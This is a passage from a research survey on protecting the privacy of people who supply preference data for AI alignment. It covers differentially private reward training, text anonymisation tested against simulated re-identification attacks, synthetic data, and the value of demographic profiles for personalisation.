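Training on the reversed choices as if they were real makes preferences look weaker than they are. If 80 per cent of people prefer response A, only about 64 per cent of the records will show it, and the reward model will learn a gap of 0.57 instead of 1.39. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, correct for this by changing the quantity that training minimises. If p is the probability that a record is true, the loss for each comparison becomes

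loss = −p × log P(recorded choice) + (1 − p) × log P(other choice)

Averaged over the random reversals, this loss equals the original loss multiplied by 2p − 1, so training moves the model toward the correct gap. However, individual updates vary more.

Jiang and colleagues developed PrivDPO, a version for DPO. A participant's choice affects a DPO update through a single number, which sets how hard to push the model towards one response. PrivDPO adds noise only to that number, instead of to the updates for billions of parameters. For example, if the correct push is 0.5 and ε = 1, PrivDPO uses 1.08 in 73 per cent of cases and −1.08 in the rest, which averages 0.5. The table gives results for the same 3-billion-parameter model and HH data.

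| Method | What it protects | ε | New comparisons ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | None | 64.8% |
| DP-SGD | Whole comparison | 16 | 55% |
| Plain reversal | Choice | 0.5 | 58.6% |
| Plain reversal | Choice | 1 | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO | Choice | 0.5 | 59.4% |
| PrivDPO | Choice | 1 | 63.6% |

PrivDPO makes the same updates as DPO with the corrected loss, up to a constant factor, so its lead over plain reversal probably comes from the correction. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO and plain reversal rank responses almost equally well, but the average gap between preferred and rejected responses is nearly four times as large with PrivDPO. This fits the explanation, since reversal shrinks the gaps more than it changes the ranking. PrivDPO also removed almost all of the attacker's advantage in guessing choices from the training data, reducing it to less than one percentage point.

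Results on survey answers are similar. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained a model to reproduce how people in different countries answer opinion questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the model scored 0.69 before training and 0.84 after training without privacy protection. When they randomly changed some of the answers to protect privacy, it scored 0.75 at ε = 1 and 0.84 at ε = 5.

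Each of these values of ε applies to a single choice or answer. HH's 115 participants made nearly 1,500 comparisons each on average, so ε = 1 per choice adds up to nearly 1,500 per participant. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that ε adds up in the same way for their survey respondents. In another experiment, on the World Values Survey, they reworded each question 20 times. If they randomised the answer separately for each wording, as their description implies, someone who recovered all 20 randomised answers could usually work out the original answer.

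PRISM's prompts are a further difficulty because they can reveal more than the ratings do. Protecting only the choice suits Community Alignment better, at least for conversations that began with a ready-made prompt. Even then, developers often start by training the model to imitate the preferred responses, which reveals the choices before any protection begins. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by training on both responses equally.

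### Protecting everything a person contributed

Random reversal works badly when the unit of privacy is a person, because all of that person's choices share one privacy budget. If someone made 50 comparisons and the total ε is 8, each choice gets 0.16, and the recorded choice matches the real one only 54 per cent of the time. With a fixed number of participants, collecting more choices from each makes the result less accurate.

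In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead average each person's gradients, as in user-level DP-SGD, but add less noise. Their method first checks privately whether most people's average gradients are close together. If so, it discards the outliers and adds only enough noise to hide differences within the remaining cluster. More comparisons per person make each average more stable, so the cluster can be tighter and the noise smaller.

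They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using 1,800 users with 50 comparisons each, which is not far from the size of Community Alignment. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries the same 2-billion-parameter model wrote before preference training. The privately trained model won 63 per cent of the time at ε = 8 but only 39 per cent at the stricter ε = 3, where training on the feedback made the summaries worse by GPT-4's judgement.

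Discarding outliers is a sensible way to reduce noise when everyone is judging the same quality, such as whether a summary is accurate. It is risky in a dataset collected to record disagreement, because a participant whose values differ sharply from most others' may produce the kind of gradient that the method removes. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this happens to minority groups.

### The cost for a whole language model

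Fine-tuning a model privately on human feedback does not protect the text it was trained on earlier. Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model, privately from the start, with ε of at most 2. The team used batches of about 518,000 text sequences to keep the noise small, and ran 100,000 updates. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also tests how many statements in the model's answers are true.

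| Test (score in per cent) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

The VaultGemma team describe the model's performance as similar to that of an unprotected model from about five years earlier. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap, since Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training recipe. The team found no memorised text when they gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages, whereas every unprotected Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

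VaultGemma's guarantee also protects a unit smaller than a person, one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The total ε for someone whose writing filled 50 sequences could therefore be as high as 100. Some documents also appeared up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee covers each copy separately.

### Why personalisation conflicts with the guarantee

User-level privacy tightly limits personalisation. Suppose a participant made 67 choices, each equally likely to go either way judging from other people's data. If a developer releases a model with user-level privacy at ε = 1 (and δ = 0), nobody can use it to guess those choices with an average accuracy above about 59 per cent, because the model can reveal only a small, fixed amount of information about the person's whole record, including all 67 choices. If the guarantee instead applied to each choice separately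 at ε = 1, the limit would be 73 per cent.

The limit doesn't apply to preferences that many participants share, so a released model trained with differential privacy can serve large groups well, but it can't accurately describe an individual.

### Keeping a personal part with each user

Joint differential privacy gets around this conflict by changing who sees the output. As *Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021) explains, it protects a person's data from everyone else but lets that person make full use of it. Let D and D′ differ only in person i's data, and let M₋ᵢ be everything the procedure gives to people other than i. The requirement is

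Pr[M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The formula does not include the output that person i receives, so that output can depend on i's data to any extent.

*Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning* (2022) describes a way to meet this requirement called the billboard model. A server publishes information that it learned from everyone under ordinary differential privacy. Each user then combines it with their own data, which they don't share, to build a personal model. For alignment, the shared part could be a program that scores any response on ten features, such as bluntness or religious tone, and the personal part could be ten weights:

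reward for person i = wᵢ₁ × f₁(response) + … + wᵢ₁₀ × f₁₀(response)

Fitting ten weights on shared features for each participant takes far less data than fitting a whole reward model, so a few dozen comparisons from that participant might be enough. *Private Model Personalization Revisited* (2025) proves bounds on the error of a similar design under user-level privacy. If someone cares about a quality that the shared features miss, no choice of weights will capture it. The model in *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) allows for this by giving each user a few extra parameters.

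In 2009, Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov ran an early test of this approach on the Netflix Prize data. They split several of the contest's leading methods into two phases. The first used differential privacy to learn how ratings of different films were correlated, and the second combined those correlations with a subscriber's own ratings to make recommendations. The adapted methods still predicted ratings more accurately than Netflix's own system. *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (2017) introduced a method that protects all of a user's ratings together.

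The Netflix dataset covered about 320 times as many people as PRISM. For the same privacy guarantee, the noise added to an average over all participants would be about 320 times as large in PRISM, so the success with film ratings does not show that a few thousand participants are enough.

The personal part of the model also has to stay private. Joint differential privacy does not protect users' personal weights from a company that stores them on its own servers, or from a breach. Keeping the weights on users' devices is not sufficient either. In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026), each client keeps a small set of preference parameters and shares only changes to a common base model. Those changes also depend on the client's data, although the paper presents this design as a privacy advantage. *ORDERS* (2026), which uses a similar split for another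 task, warns that keeping part of a model local does not by itself provide differential privacy. The developer still has to clip the shared changes and add noise to them.

### Whether small groups lose more

Clipping and noise can both weaken the influence of a small group. Suppose 95 people's gradients have length 1, while five people whom the model predicts badly have gradients of length 4 in the opposite direction. The five account for 20 of the 115 units of total gradient length, or 17 per cent. If the developer clips every gradient to length 1, their share falls to 5 per cent. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 would then be as large as their combined contribution, but only about a twentieth of the majority's.

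Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found in several tasks that private training reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups. It widened a gender classifier's accuracy gap between white and black faces. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports an experiment in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for well-represented classes and by 68 for an underrepresented one. But in two datasets about people, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. How difficult a group is to predict may matter as much as its size.

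Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the unequal loss. One is to give each group its own clipping limit, which requires the developer to know who belongs to which group. Another, from *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022), scales gradients by a common factor where possible, so that clipping distorts their overall direction less. *Taming the Triangle* (2023), a review, reports that PATE caused less inequality than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data and reveals only their noisy votes. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), a 2023 study attributed much of the inequality to developers reusing training settings chosen for models without privacy protection.

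This evidence comes mostly from classifiers. None of the private alignment experiments described here compares demographic groups, so it is unknown how much private training would disadvantage PRISM's Sikh or Indigenous participants. PRISM has only three Sikh and eight Indigenous participants, so clipping would leave each group with very little influence on a shared model at any useful level of noise.

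### What happens to the dataset

Private training protects people only from those who see the released model. Like noisy statistics, it doesn't protect participants whose records are already public, as PRISM's are. The base model may also have been trained on those files, since developers collect much of their training text from the web.

The method is most useful when a team never publishes the records. But outside researchers then get only the finished model, so they can't check how individuals answered, compare groups that the team did not consider, or fit a different kind of reward model. A private reward model can still help produce data for them. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) describes DPPrefSyn, a system that fits a private reward model to real choices and then uses it to create artificial comparisons from public prompts.

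## Rewriting transcripts and generating synthetic ones

Synthetic comparisons can help train a model, but they do not show how real people talk to models. To let outside researchers read conversations, a team must either edit the real ones or publish synthetic ones. It can edit real conversations by masking names and places, having a language model rewrite revealing details, or replacing words at random. It can generate synthetic conversations with a model trained on the real ones or a model that plays the participants.

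### Masking named entities

Entity masking works on one text at a time. A program labels every word or phrase that appears to name a person, place, organisation or date, then replaces it with a placeholder or a realistic substitute, such as a different surname. Masking covers much more than PRISM's scan, which checked only for phone numbers and email addresses.

Masking can work very well against an attacker who relies on names. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) describes a test that masked whatever any of 13 detection programs flagged. Before masking, an attack that matched people across 58,636 Enron emails ranked the right person first 72 per cent of the time. Masking reduced this to 0.9 per cent, or 3.9 per cent if the attacker could train a program for the task. When the test masked only what at least two programs flagged, 1,816 names stayed in the text instead of 152, and the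 success rate without such training rose from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent. But masking everything that any program flagged also removed more than a third of the harmless words.

An attacker who searches the web for the facts in a text does not need names, because a job, a project and a span of years can be enough to single someone out. Wen and Li used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, to mask the entities in their sample of 143 identifiable synthetic interviews, then ran all 12 model configurations on them again. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of the interviews. Presidio would find nothing to mask in the description of the PRISM participant imagined earlier, who teaches at the only secondary school on a small island.

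Wen and Li also tried other edits on the same interviews. The table gives the average success rate of the 12 configurations.

| Edit | Characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Entity masking | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Entity masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Deleting phrases that a trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true facts with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

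Wen and Li trained a small model to delete risky phrases, using records of earlier attacks that showed what the attackers had searched for. To insert false facts, they gave a language model each person's true attributes and had it replace every one it found with a plausible alternative. This stopped all 12 attack configurations on 44 of the 143 interviews.

False facts failed to stop more attacks for two reasons. The model sometimes missed a second passage that revealed the same attribute, which the attacker could search for. Some of the stronger attackers noticed the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors and kept the candidate who fitted everything else. A wrong university does little to protect someone whose project, field and career history are still correct. False facts also damage the data, because a researcher can't tell which statements are true.

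Wen and Li also tested an instruction telling the attacking model not to identify anyone. It reduced the attack's average success rate to 21.6 per cent, but a real attacker can leave the instruction out.

### Why the share of identifiers removed misleads

Developers usually grade masking tools by recall, the share of labelled identifiers that a tool removes. Suppose a text gives a woman's sex, marital status, citizenship, date of birth and ZIP code. A tool that removes the first three scores 60 per cent. But if 10,000 people live in her ZIP code, there is about a 70 per cent chance that nobody else there shares her date of birth, so the text could still identify her. A tool that removes only the date of birth and ZIP code scores 40 per cent, even though the remaining details fit millions of women.

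In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure what an attacker can still work out from the edited text. They took records of real people from US census microdata, picked five attributes from each, and added an invented direct identifier such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical appointment, a meeting or a chatbot conversation containing these details. After a tool had edited the text, GPT-4.1 acted as the attacker and tried to guess them. A correct guess of the direct identifier counted as re-identification. Otherwise, Krčo and colleagues used Rocher's correctness formula to calculate the chance that the guessed attributes would lead to the right person in the US, and counted the person as re-identified if that chance was above one in five.

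Presidio left 41 per cent of people re-identifiable when the text stated their details in a standard form, and 77 per cent when it used slang or unusual formatting. GPT-4.1, with a general prompt for removing personal information, left 26 and 58 per cent re-identifiable in the same two cases. When the text only hinted at the details, the attacker re-identified 32 per cent of people from the unedited text, 30 per cent after Presidio and 19 per cent after GPT-4.1. Krčo and colleagues chose people who were easy to single out, so these figures are better for comparing tools than for estimating the risk in ordinary conversations.

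How well masking works can also depend on the language. In a smaller test with standard wording, Presidio left 48 per cent of people re-identifiable in English, 88 per cent in Spanish and 86 per cent in Chinese, while GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three. A team masking Community Alignment, which includes conversations in several languages, would need to test each language separately.

### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

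A language model can also remove identifying clues other than names. Staab and colleagues (2025) start with a text and a list of attributes to hide. One model acts as the attacker and guesses those attributes from the text. A second model edits the passages that revealed them, and the two repeat this until the guesses fail or they reach a set number of rounds. In the island example, the rewrite might say that the participant works for a public service in a rural area and wants to oppose its closure. *GRASP* (2026) describes training one small model to do both jobs, so that a team can run the process on its own computers without sending private text to an outside company.

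How well the method works depends heavily on the list of attributes. When Krčo and colleagues supplied exactly the attributes that their test measured, only 2 per cent of people remained re-identifiable from standard wording. The figure was 44 per cent with five of those attributes chosen at random, and 56 per cent with Presidio's general list. A team preparing real conversations does not know in advance which details, such as a rare illness or an unusual hobby, could identify each participant.

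AURA, a system from Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, makes a separate list for each transcript. It works in four steps:

1. **Find the risky details.** A model with web search tries to identify the speaker. From the evidence it finds, AURA adds attributes such as research area or career stage to a standard list of eight, which includes age, location and occupation. It also summarises what a researcher might want to learn from the transcript.
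2. **Mask them.** AURA runs the attack-and-edit loop without web search, since searching in every round would cost too much. It then compares the result with the original and masks only the passages that changed.
3. **Rebuild only those passages.** A model writes several sets of replacements, using the surrounding text and the summary. Everything outside the masks keeps its original wording.
4. **Select a version.** AURA first sets aside versions that are still too specific. From the rest, it picks the one that leaks least to a simulated attacker, and uses the amount of research content lost only to break ties.

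The order in the last step means that a slightly safer version wins even if it is much less useful.

### Results on 53 real interviews

Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's interviews. Three models with web search tried to identify the speakers, and an attempt counted as successful if the model included the right name among its guesses. To measure usefulness, the researchers listed facts about each speaker's background and facts about how that person used AI. They paired every background fact with every usage fact from the same interview, and counted a pair as surviving only if a reader could still recover both.

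| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Research content surviving |
|---|---|---|
| AURA, standard list plus added attributes | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| AURA, standard list only | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| Earlier model-based method | 10–12 | 66% |
| Rewriting in one step, short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| Rewriting in one step, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 97% |
| Entity masking | 26–40 | 96% |
| Word-level noise, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
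| Word-level noise, ε = 50 per word | 2–9 | 51% |
| Word-level noise, ε = 140 per word | 4–10 | 59% |

Most of AURA's privacy gain comes from the added attributes. With the standard list and the same underlying model, AURA allowed about as many identifications as the earlier method but kept more of the research content, because it didn't change the rest of the transcript.

AURA's versions with added attributes kept 96 to 98 per cent of the facts about how people used AI, but only 70 to 75 per cent of the facts about who they were. That loss may be acceptable for a study of how people use AI, but it is more serious for a study of whether religious and non-religious people want different things from a model, unless a separate profile still records their religion. Keeping that profile would give attackers back some of the information the rewrite removed.

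Rewriting can also add errors. People who checked AURA's passages against the originals found no false information in 87 per cent of them, compared with 81 per cent for the earlier method and 50 per cent for rewriting with a short instruction. The last two figures are based on only 16 passages each.

The test set is hard because Li and colleagues ran a web-search attack on all 1,250 interviews and kept only those in which it found a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Every method should therefore protect ordinary transcripts better than these. The selection also left only 53 interviews, so the estimated identification rates are imprecise. Even where an attacker identified none of the 53, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate reaches 6.7 per cent, and for seven identifications it runs from about 5 to 25 per cent. No speaker has confirmed an identity, and AURA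 gives no formal guarantee against a better attacker.

### Replacing words at random

Word-level noise applies differential privacy to a single text. For each word, a language model estimates which other words could fit, and the algorithm picks a replacement at random, favouring better fits.

The results in the table are poor because the text becomes unreadable long before the formal protection becomes meaningful. Suppose the algorithm chooses among 50,000 words, using the version of randomised response from the emoji example. At ε = 10, it would keep the right word only about 31 per cent of the time, too seldom for readable text. One interview processed at that setting contains the phrase "compassion anderson hz vascular extant". Yet the same ε applies to every word, so the total for an 800-word transcript is 8,000, which is too high to give a meaningful guarantee.

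At higher values of ε the text is easier to read, but it also reveals more to attackers. Krčo and colleagues tested another word-level method at ε = 11, and 88 per cent of people were still re-identifiable from texts that stated their details. That method calibrates its noise to the distance between words, so its ε is not directly comparable. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark of private text generators, leaves out methods that turn each private text into one published text. Such methods either break the privacy guarantee or need local differential privacy, which is unnecessarily strict when a trusted team already holds the data.

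### Synthetic conversations under differential privacy

A trusted team can instead use the whole collection to produce new conversations, none of which corresponds to one participant. The practical guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes three approaches. The team can fine-tune a language model with DP-SGD and sample text from it, which gives the best quality when there is enough private data. It can also add privacy protection as a model generates each word. The third approach, private evolution, starts with candidate texts written by a public model. The team uses noisy measurements to find the candidates most similar to the private collection, keeps and varies those, and repeats the process.

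As with private training, the team must decide whether ε protects one conversation or everything a person wrote. The generator learns common patterns much better than rare facts. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tested whether a model trained on synthetic text could answer questions about the original collection. Models learned much more from text generated without privacy protection than from text generated at ε = 10, or even at ε = 100. One likely cause is that DP-SGD clips the large gradients produced by rare names and numbers. Some of the private text still scored moderately on a standard measure of similarity, so text can resemble the original while leaving out the facts that made it useful. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) reports that grammatical correctness fell by at least 9 per cent and the variety of word pairs by at least 10 per cent.

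The remaining privacy risk is also uneven across records. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) tested whether synthetic text reveals that a particular record was in the private data. For unusual records, the best attacks ranked a real member above a non-member 79 to 83 per cent of the time without differential privacy and 55 to 65 per cent of the time with it. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Differential privacy protected unusual records less than randomly chosen ones, and about a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the remaining exposure. The most exposed records changed from one release to the next, so a team could not remove those participants beforehand.

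### Synthetic preferences

DPPrefSyn creates artificial comparisons from public prompts, so it doesn't need to generate private ones. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) represent each real comparison as the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses. They sort these differences into five clusters under differential privacy and fit a small private reward model to each. A language model then writes five responses to every public prompt. The system picks a cluster with probability proportional to its size, and labels the response that the cluster's reward model scores highest as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected.

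On Anthropic's HH data at ε = 2, a model trained on the artificial comparisons beat the human-preferred responses 56 per cent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. A model trained on the real comparisons without privacy protection did so 39 per cent of the time. This difference does not show that the artificial data describe people's preferences better, because a stronger language model wrote their responses, and training on good responses improves a model whatever the participants thought. In a separate test on OpenAssistant, changing only the model that wrote the responses raised the score from 52 to 87 per cent.

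The clusters are a sensible way to keep some disagreement in the data, and several worked better than one. But they group comparisons rather than people, so one participant's choices can end up in several clusters. They also have no demographic labels, and the system discards any cluster that is too small, so a researcher could not use the result to check whether Indigenous participants disagreed with everyone else. The privacy guarantee also covers a single comparison rather than a person.

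### Simulated participants

A team can avoid using real people's private conversations by giving a language model a demographic profile and asking it to answer as that person. If the profile is invented, the output exposes no participant. However, the answers reflect what the model has learned to expect of such people, which may differ from what they think.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models' answers with real answers from a US survey and the World Values Survey. When asked for the probability of each answer, the models closely matched the overall distribution of US answers. But they predicted individuals' answers no better than a table of the most common answer for each demographic profile, and much worse on the World Values Survey. They also made disagreements between groups two to four times as large as in reality. Political views explain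 about 1.5 per cent of the real variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

Other research finds too little variety in simulated answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated people varied less than the real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes. Both findings can be true, because a model can make people within each group too similar while exaggerating the differences between groups. Suppose two equally large groups score a response 48 and 52 on average, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group. Group membership then explains 1 per cent of the variation. If a model gives averages of 45 and 55, with a standard deviation of 5, far fewer people differ widely from their group's average, and group membership explains half of the variation.

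Models sometimes invent differences between groups as well as exaggerating real ones. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 models to rate texts with and without a demographic profile, then compared the ratings with those of real people from each group. In models trained to follow instructions, adding the profile "Black" moved the ratings further from those of Black participants on average, and the effect was largest for offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black participants rated texts 0.052 more offensive than the average participant did, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the profile "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Larger models did not respond to profiles more accurately. The study covers only three rating tasks in English, but its results are a clear reason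 not to fill gaps in an alignment dataset with simulated ratings.

*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that models understate how much people differ in life satisfaction but largely preserve how that spread varies with social and economic position. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues that a group's average judgement is easier to estimate than the range of judgements within it. Simulated participants may therefore be good enough for testing software or piloting a questionnaire, but they are a poor substitute for PRISM, which was meant to record disagreement that an average hides.

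More detail about each person can restore some of the missing variety, as *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* notes. A team could add a participant's self-description, past ratings or earlier conversations to the profile. But the model might repeat those details in its answers, so the team would again have to check the text for anything that identifies a real person.

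## What personalised alignment loses when data are protected

Making a profile less specific, removing a participant code and rewriting a conversation all make re-identification harder, but they harm different kinds of research. A study of whether a model works as well for older people as for younger ones needs participants' ages. Adapting a model to one person requires that person's earlier ratings, but may not require their age. How much a protection harms research therefore depends on which fields it changes and how researchers would have used them.

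### What PRISM's profiles show about groups

Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts in PRISM into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted what a participant asked about. They controlled for whether the instructions had steered the conversation towards values or controversy. Eleven per cent of the estimated identity effects were significant at a threshold that about 1 per cent would pass by chance. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

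These effects are real but modest. Of the groups of closely similar prompts, 84 per cent came from at least as varied a mix of people as a random draw would produce. In one group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People who asked much the same question still preferred different responses.

Demographic profiles also let researchers check whether model rankings differ between groups. Among the 21 models in PRISM, one version of Llama fell seven places when only participants from Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places when only participants from Africa were. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans. Some of this movement is probably noise, since random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different orders among the top ten. But researchers could not study whether rankings differ between regions such as Asia and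 Africa if the file recorded only "Western" and "other".

No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the representative US sample, the most popular model would be a participant's first choice 45 per cent of the time against three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative panels, but left non-white participants worse off. Without the ethnicity column, a researcher would have seen only the overall improvement.

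### Disagreement within each country

Knowing a person's country is a poor substitute for knowing their values. Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four responses, three of which the team had written or edited to express different values.

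They scored the choices on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from prioritising economic and physical security to prioritising self-expression. In all five countries most people were near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. A model tuned to the average Indian or the average American would therefore suit many Indians and Americans badly.

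The same study gives a reason for caution about any measurement made with PRISM. When Zhang and colleagues scored 21 language models on these scales, the models' answers covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences, nearly all of them secular and self-expressive. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, a model's four responses included none that was traditional, or none that stressed security. PRISM's participants could rate only the responses that 2023 models gave them, so someone who wanted a religious answer to a question about grief may have had four secular ones to choose from. Standard training methods could not learn either scale from PRISM's responses, so removing the religion column may appear to harm personalisation less than it would in a dataset with more varied responses.

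### How well demographics predict one person's ratings

A profile field can reveal a difference between group averages and still be a poor predictor of an individual's judgements. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets in which people had judged whether texts were toxic, polite, ironic and so on. The participants' recorded characteristics, which included demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6 per cent of the variation in judgements, and under 5 per cent in most of the datasets. Differences between the texts explained much more.

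For a sense of scale, suppose that people's scores for a response have a standard deviation of 25 points. If demographics explain 10 per cent of the variance, knowing them reduces the typical error of a prediction to

25 × √(1 − 0.10) ≈ 23.7

which is an improvement of barely more than one point.

Politics is the exception, as the same kinds of characteristics explained 72 per cent of the variation in how people voted in a 2012 US election survey. Hu and Collier suggest that polarisation has made votes unusually predictable, whereas the hatefulness of a tweet is more open to personal interpretation. Ratings of PRISM's conversations about abortion and immigration may resemble votes more than judgements of politeness, but the PRISM survey did not ask about politics.

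Hu and Collier used simple regressions, which could miss more complicated patterns. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model to find them. They combined five datasets of texts labelled by 2,614 Americans, including conversations from DICES. Their model had the same design as many reward models. One version received only the text, and others also received the participant's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary code for the participant, or both.

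When the model had already trained on other labels by the same people, the demographic profile improved its predictions a little and the code improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the code alone. For people whose labels the model had not trained on, neither the profile nor the code helped noticeably. This is unsurprising for the code, which means nothing for a new person, but the profile should have helped if the model had learned how, say, older women tend to judge offensive comments, because it could have applied this to an older woman it had not seen before.

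Orlikowski and colleagues found the explanation by comparing participants who had a unique combination of attributes with those who had a common one. The profile improved predictions mostly for the unique participants and hardly at all for the rest, because the model was using rare profiles as identifying codes. K-anonymity removes unique profiles, so a publisher who blurred the demographic columns to achieve it would lose most of the gain, but could recover it by giving each participant a random code that reveals nothing by itself.

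The evidence is mixed. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and others in which demographics improved predictions and codes made them worse. They also suggest another interpretation of their own result, that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. Their data cover only Americans and only four attributes, so they provide little evidence about religion or country of birth.

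### What earlier ratings add

A code helps because it links a person's ratings, which a model can also use directly. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared how much different kinds of information about a participant improved a model's predictions of that person's remaining ratings: demographics, examples of earlier ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's values inferred from those earlier ratings by another language model. The test participants were all new to the model, so using ratings this way requires a few from each person but no retraining.

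Earlier ratings helped most in general, followed by value profiles and then demographics. Demographics beat value profiles in only one dataset, a survey of political opinions that recorded each respondent's political affiliation. In the four large datasets, the best value profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information in the earlier ratings. Combining profiles with demographics usually worked better than using profiles alone, so demographics may restore some of what is lost when ratings are summarised as profiles.

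PRISM was one of the two small datasets in the comparison. The order was the same there, but the margins of error were large. Sorensen and colleagues used only the first turn of each conversation, which left fewer than six ratings per participant, and some of those were reserved for testing.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that adding a user's past interactions to a reward model's input made it less accurate than giving it no history. Its remedy is to have another model first infer from the history what the user is likely to want from an answer to the current question. The history need not consist of conversations. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes useful profiles built entirely from a respondent's answers to other survey questions. This is encouraging for privacy, since survey answers are harder to trace to a person than free text.

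Swapping similar people's records to hide their identities, as the US census did with households, would probably damage personalisation. *PRIME* (2025), a system that predicts which arguments will persuade a particular Reddit user, performed best with the user's own history. Its accuracy dropped sharply with another person's history, and a similar user's history reduced it more than a dissimilar one's. This result may not hold for other tasks.

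### A test with PRISM's own participants

These findings suggest that a publisher could blur the demographic columns while losing little individual personalisation, and that the participant code accounts for most of the value and much of the risk. The *PRISM-X* experiment tests this directly. In 2025, two years after PRISM, researchers brought back 530 of its participants to talk to four models without knowing which was which.

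One was an ordinary version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. Another was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings pooled together, which requires no code. A third also learned a set of numbers for each participant, which it found through that person's PRISM code. These numbers are a weighted mixture of components that all participants share:

personal input for participant i = wᵢ₁ × V₁ + … + wᵢₖ × Vₖ

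The model learns the shared components V and the personal weights w from the ratings, and places the result in front of the person's prompt. The last model was given a written description of the participant instead of being trained on ratings. For some people this description contained only demographics, and for others it also included a summary of their past conversations and preferences.

| Model | What it used | Chosen as best first response | Average rating compared with ordinary Llama (0–100 scale) |
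|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | No PRISM data | 22.0% | 0 |
| Pooled training | Everyone's ratings, without codes | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Individual training | Everyone's ratings, with codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Written description | Demographics, with or without a summary of the person's history | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The result supports the first half of the suggestion. The description based on demographics alone earned an average rating of 52, compared with 59 when the summary was added and 65 for individual training. But this does not show that demographics make a model worse, because the models with written descriptions gave shorter responses and participants tended to prefer longer ones. Adjusting for length removed most of these models' disadvantage in the rankings.

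Pooled training achieved about three quarters of the total improvement, and the code added only about 1.5 points out of 100. A team that removed PRISM's codes and shuffled the comparisons could still have trained the pooled model. The code may therefore be less valuable than the labelling experiments imply, at least for producing responses that people like.

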